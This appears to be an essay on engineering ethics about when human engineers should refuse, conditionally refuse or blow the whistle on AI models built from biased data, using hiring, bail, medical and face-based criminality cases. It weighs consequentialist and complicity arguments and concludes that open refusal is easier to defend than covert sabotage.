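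People who reject consequentialism reply that the engineer is responsible for what she does, and the company and her replacement for what they do. A thief can't excuse himself by pointing out that another thief was on the way. Consequentialists think this puts her clean conscience ahead of the women the model will reject. The two sides disagree most when a careless replacement is certain to take over, but both can support a refusal when nobody is lined up to do the work.

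### The public interest and biased humans

Professional codes require engineers to protect the public, which includes both the women a hiring model would wrongly reject and the women recruiters are wrongly rejecting now. If an engineer refuses to use the biased data, the company will probably keep relying on those recruiters, who may be more biased than the model.

The best-known study of this kind, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), compared the bail decisions of New York City judges with an algorithm that predicted whether defendants would miss a court date if released before trial. In a simulation, following the algorithm cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in missed dates. It could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

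One of the researchers, Sendhil Mullainathan, has also written that judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones, and that the same judge treats similar cases differently from day to day.

Kleinberg and colleagues could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they relied on the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the algorithm to select which of them to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges. The Minneapolis Fed, part of America's central bank, points out that the same missing information may make decision-makers too harsh, because nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have come to court.

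The simulation also assumed that judges would obey the algorithm, but real judges may use its scores selectively. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about fictional offenders, some with a risk score attached. Seeing a score lowered the probability that they would imprison an affluent defendant from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for a relatively poor one. The scores therefore reversed which group the judges treated more harshly.

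People can also predict almost as well as software. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* cites a study by Dressel and Farid in which online volunteers with little or no expertise correctly predicted reoffending 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

The bail result applies poorly to the hypothetical company's hiring records. Courts record whether each released defendant turned up, so the bail algorithm learned from an outcome that didn't depend on a judge's opinion of the defendant. The hiring model would learn from the recruiters' opinions, including any prejudice they share.

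Still, an engineer who refuses should consider how the company will choose candidates without the model. If an audit showed that the model recommended more of the suitable women than the recruiters did, and was no worse for anyone else, refusing to use it would leave women worse off. A manager who claims that the model is fairer than the recruiters needs the same audit to prove it. Engineers therefore have good reason to make such an audit a condition of going ahead.

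### Scarce skills and company incentives

Engineers can sometimes change a company's plans because it needs them. *Why STEM Students Need to Learn Design Refusal*, an article from the American college association AAC&U, reports that Axon, the maker of the Taser, created an AI ethics board after its executives realised that they "wouldn't be able to hire the best engineers" without one. It also describes how Google employees successfully protested against a secret Pentagon contract in 2018. *Beyond technical fixes* (Weaver, 2026) reports that thousands took part and that the contract involved using AI to interpret video, which could have improved the targeting of drone strikes.

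Both companies were worried about losing many engineers. When only one engineer refuses, the company's clients, deadlines and expected profit usually stay the same, and AI agents have made individual engineers easier to do without. Weaver, who interviewed data scientists, argues that personal virtue and professional codes can't deal with harm caused by how power is distributed among companies, governments and the public.

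People have argued about individual responsibility in engineering for decades. *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) describes one camp that thinks it futile to expect engineers to be "moral heroes" in workplaces that discourage responsibility, and wants to reform the organisations instead. Another camp thinks individuals matter all the more in large organisations, where everyone can blame the group. An engineer can act on both views by making her work conditional on a change of procedure. For example, she could refuse to train the hiring model until the company requires a subgroup test and a named person's approval for every model that affects applicants. That would also change her manager's incentives for later datasets.

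An engineer who resigns over biased data may also leave the next dataset to colleagues who won't notice its faults. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people in a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. If the people who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses its best critics.

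Hirschman also saw that staying can become an excuse. He discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign, partly because each believed he could do some good from inside. As the policy got worse, staying seemed more necessary. An engineer can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as a launch without the promised test. Hirschman thought complaints carry more weight when the person making them might leave, so telling her manager what she has decided may give her more influence, provided she can afford to leave.

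### Refusal as a design choice

Engineers are trained to solve the problems they are given, so declining to build something can feel like failure. Some researchers want engineers to treat refusal as an ordinary design decision. In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) proposed a conference session on when and how to say no. Their one-page outline consists mostly of questions, including whether engineers should rely on intuition and how they could defend a refusal to their superiors. In *What I Won't Build*, the linguist and developer Rachael Tatman (2020) said that narrowing the accuracy gap between groups mattered less to her than whether a system should exist.

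Cifor, Garcia and colleagues (2019) went further in the *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, a list of ten refusals, each paired with a commitment. They reject keeping data about people in use forever, and want it retired when it no longer serves the people it describes. On that view, the hypothetical company shouldn't train a model on old CVs even if its recruiters had been fair, because the rejected applicants gain nothing from it. *Data Feminism for AI* (2024) similarly treats refusing to work with data, on political or personal grounds, as a choice people should have guidance on.

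AAC&U describes one such refusal. Students at Olin College in Massachusetts agreed to build a tool for a charity that would collect online data to identify victims of human trafficking. They withdrew after realising that someone could use it against voluntary sex workers or the victims themselves, and that they could not control whom the charity targeted or whether it passed data to the police. A Stanford researcher worked on a related project with Brazil's government, which also had services to support victims. His data described companies with suspect supply chains instead of individual victims. The contrast suggests that the students objected to their tool's design and use rather than to all data about trafficking.

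Engineers who refuse every biased dataset may have nothing left to work with. Cifor and colleagues themselves say that data is always an interpretation, and every dataset leaves something out. An engineer who rejects a particular dataset should therefore be able to name the group it disadvantages, the use that would harm them and, if possible, the size of the effect. Every steel beam has flaws too, and engineers reject only the beams that are too weak for the load. AAC&U similarly describes refusal as the start of a discussion about what to build instead.

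More fundamentally, engineers have no special authority to decide what is fair. Nobody elected them, and surveys suggest that AI developers' values differ from the public's. Reasonable measures of fairness can conflict, and knowing how to calculate them doesn't qualify anyone to choose between them for everyone else. An engineer who refused to release any model that recommended men and women at different rates would impose a contested view of fairness on the company, and perhaps on the applicants.

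Managers have no special authority over fairness either. Barocas and colleagues note that someone above the engineer usually makes the final decision, and they ask who ought to make it. An engineer who flags a gap or asks for a test is informing that decision, not making it, and the clients, regulators or managers she informs may have a better claim to make it. If the company hides the gap from them, it weakens its claim that someone other than the engineer should decide.

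This objection also conflicts with the argument from scarce skills. If the company can easily replace the engineer, her refusal imposes her view on nobody, but it achieves little. If the company can't replace her, her refusal is close to a veto, and she owes others a better justification for it. An engineer in that position has more reason to refuse conditionally, on terms that people with different ideas of fairness could accept.

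### When may an engineer go public?

The philosopher Richard De George set out the standard conditions for whistleblowing. He developed them in writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes them. Engineers may go public about a product's safety if:

1. the product will do "serious and considerable" harm;
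2. they have told their superiors;
3. they have exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public only if two further conditions hold:

4. they have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company is wrong;
5. strong evidence shows that publicity will prevent the harm.

De George had physical danger in mind. Harm from biased data usually appears as a difference in rates, and often nobody can say which individuals it affected. It can still be serious, because if a model misses disease more often in women, some women will go untreated.

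Hiring is a harder case. Losing one interview is a small harm compared with a burning car, but thousands of people can lose interviews because of one model. Glover's example of the bandits suggests that many small harms can add up to a serious one. The Ethics Centre gives a later wording of De George's first condition that fits a hiring system more easily, because it covers serious harm that a firm does to employees or the public through its "product or policy".

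The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered a case in which an engineer had objected to unsatisfactory plans and unjustified public spending on defence. The board thought it would be too narrow to dismiss the case just because nobody's health or safety was at risk. But in a later decision, reproduced in TU Delft's *2.3.4 NSPE Verdict*, the board treated such disputes as matters of personal conscience and warned that whistleblowers may lose their jobs. By analogy, an engineer would be allowed to disclose a biased hiring model but would have no professional duty to do so.

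De George's demand for convincing evidence is harder to meet when the harm is statistical. A photograph of a burnt fuel tank may persuade an observer straight away, but a gap in error rates will do so only if the trial included enough people. Even then, the observer could accept the figures but doubt that the gap is unfair. The engineer may also have no lawful way to show anyone the records.

The engineer will also rarely have strong evidence that publicity would work. Published tests pushed some companies to improve their face-analysis programs, but other companies have ignored similar warnings. De George's conditions will therefore sometimes permit an engineer to disclose a biased dataset but will seldom require her to.

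Davis thought that real whistleblowers fit these conditions so badly that the theory must be wrong. *On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006) calls his three objections the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. First, the theory calls for people to make heavy sacrifices for strangers. Second, many whistleblowers reveal wrongdoing that does no serious harm of the kind De George meant. Third, whistleblowers often fail to prevent the harm, or speak too late. Davis's main example was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified about the space shuttle *Challenger* after it had exploded. His testimony couldn't save the crew, but complicity could still explain why he had a duty to testify.

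Davis's account suits biased data better in one respect, because it doesn't require an engineer to predict whether disclosure will work. But it does require her to be right that the company is doing wrong, which she may not know without tests that the company refuses to run. Kline defends De George's approach, arguing that Davis misread both the theory and the cases, and that complicity can't explain why governments and the public protect whistleblowers despite the damage to companies. Preventing harm explains that protection well, but complicity may still explain why the duty to speak falls on the engineer who built the model and not on everyone who has heard about it.

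Others question whether whistleblowing should be left to individuals. According to Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, the philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola see it as part of how an organisation corrects itself, so an employee who reports a fault is doing her job. Jing objects that this assumes the organisation is already fairly open. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that whistleblowing may suit AI particularly well, because trade secrecy and the systems' complexity keep outsiders from finding wrongdoing.

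### Four cases

A company is building a program to detect skin disease, and its training set has few pictures of dark skin. The company has the money to collect more before the launch in six months. On almost every position, the engineer should keep working. The company hasn't wronged anyone yet, so there is nothing for her to be complicit in, and she can do more good by helping to fill the gap. She should report the gap and make her approval of the launch depend on separate test results for dark skin. Her answer should change if the company brings the launch forward, or if the doctors who label the new pictures are often wrong about dark skin. She might then insist that the company release the program only for the patients on whom it works, although that would deny others a useful tool.

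In another case, an engineer finds that her company's medical model has the same fault as the health-cost algorithm, and the company agrees to replace the label. A consequentialist would say she should stay and help, since few engineers who replaced her would understand the fault as well. On Davis's view, she remains complicit until the old model is no longer used. She should therefore ask whether hospitals are still using it and when the company will tell them about the fault. If the company sets no date for the change, or declines to test the new label, she has good reason to stop work on the old version.

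The answer is different when a company knows about a bias and won't test it further or disclose it. Suppose a hiring model misjudges 18% of women and 8% of men in a trial, and a manager tells the engineer to drop the matter and describe the model to clients as fair. She should refuse to approve the model or repeat that claim. The complicity argument is strong here, because she would be helping to deceive the people who could otherwise protect applicants. The manager can't defend the model by comparing it with human recruiters unless that comparison has been tested. He also can't credibly say that fairness is for others to decide while keeping the facts from them.

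De George would have her go to more senior managers and then to the board before she told anyone outside the company. Whether she may then go outside the company depends on how serious the harm is, and telling a regulator may be easier to justify than telling the press. Her case would be much weaker if the trial included only a few women, or if the company had already shared the results with its clients and an independent auditor.

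Finally, a company wants to identify likely criminals from photographs of their faces, using police pictures as training data. The pictures show whom the police arrested, and no relabelling could make it possible to predict someone's conduct from their face. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) argues for refusing such "Impossible AI" rather than trying to reform it, and warns against assuming that a system works and only needs to be fairer. This is the clearest case for outright refusal. Because there is no good version to build, even a consequentialist has little reason to take the job in order to do it better than a replacement would.

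Some critics would refuse much more. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* cites a 2024 paper by Wang and others that calls it "presumptively illegitimate" to make decisions about people by predicting their individual futures. That objection would apply to both the bail algorithm and the face-reading one, even though the bail algorithm predicted an outcome that courts record. An engineer who judges each system by whether its label measures what the company claims it does could accept the bail algorithm for further testing and reject the face-reading one.

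Her answer could also change if the dataset were used differently or to support a different claim. Arrest records can't show who will commit a crime, but they might help a court estimate how many cases it will hear next year.

### Engineers who can least afford to refuse

A junior engineer, or one whose visa depends on her job, may lose far more by refusing than a senior colleague with savings. Kenyon argues that the duty to blow the whistle should grow with a person's privilege and shrink with her vulnerability. She criticises both De George and Davis for describing a single typical whistleblower. Reporting a problem internally, which De George requires first, may be safe for someone with status and long service, but an engineer without them may be punished and have her complaint suppressed.

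Kenyon's version of De George's theory takes some account of this, since it obliges an employee to speak up only when the risk to her own wellbeing is reasonable. Kenyon wants to make explicit in the theory that this risk differs between people. Her proposal relies partly on broad traits such as race, sex and age, which are rough guides to what a particular engineer stands to lose. Asking about the engineer's visa, her savings and who depends on her income would be more accurate.

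The engineer's vulnerability doesn't reduce the harm to applicants, so someone else has to take up the duty she can't safely carry out. A senior engineer can ask junior colleagues what worries them about the data and raise those concerns under her own name. The junior engineer can still record facts, such as that the hiring rates for men and women differ and that nobody has checked why. She can also ask for other work. If she decides to refuse, she should find out what her visa and employment law allow before she tells her manager.

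Cifor and colleagues also acknowledge that not everyone can refuse safely. They commit to entering "ethically compromised spaces" such as universities and industry to change them. An engineer who keeps her job and works for better data can therefore share many of their aims.

### Why covert refusal is harder to defend

The case for covert refusal, meaning doing the work badly on purpose, is strongest when the harm is grave and refusing openly would endanger the engineer, as it might under a government that uses software to persecute people.

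In an ordinary company, open refusal has large advantages over secret sabotage. If an engineer explains why she won't use a dataset, her manager can correct her if she has misunderstood the data, or fix the problem if she hasn't. Neither can happen if she hides her objection and writes bad code instead. Sabotage may also hurt the people she wants to protect. If she deliberately weakens a hiring model and the company uses it anyway, it may reject suitable women more often than a competent version would have. Managers who discover the deception will also find it easier to dismiss honest objections from her colleagues.

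Covert refusal also takes the decision away from everyone else. When an engineer refuses openly, the company can still argue with her, accept her condition or find someone else. But an engineer who sabotages the model while pretending to follow instructions imposes her own view of fairness, so the objection that engineers have no special authority applies fully to her.

An engineer who openly refuses doesn't have to give every reason. She can simply say that she is unwilling to work on the hiring model, or that the team lacks the evidence to show it is fair. Neither statement misleads her manager about what she has done, and he can still ask someone else to look at the data.
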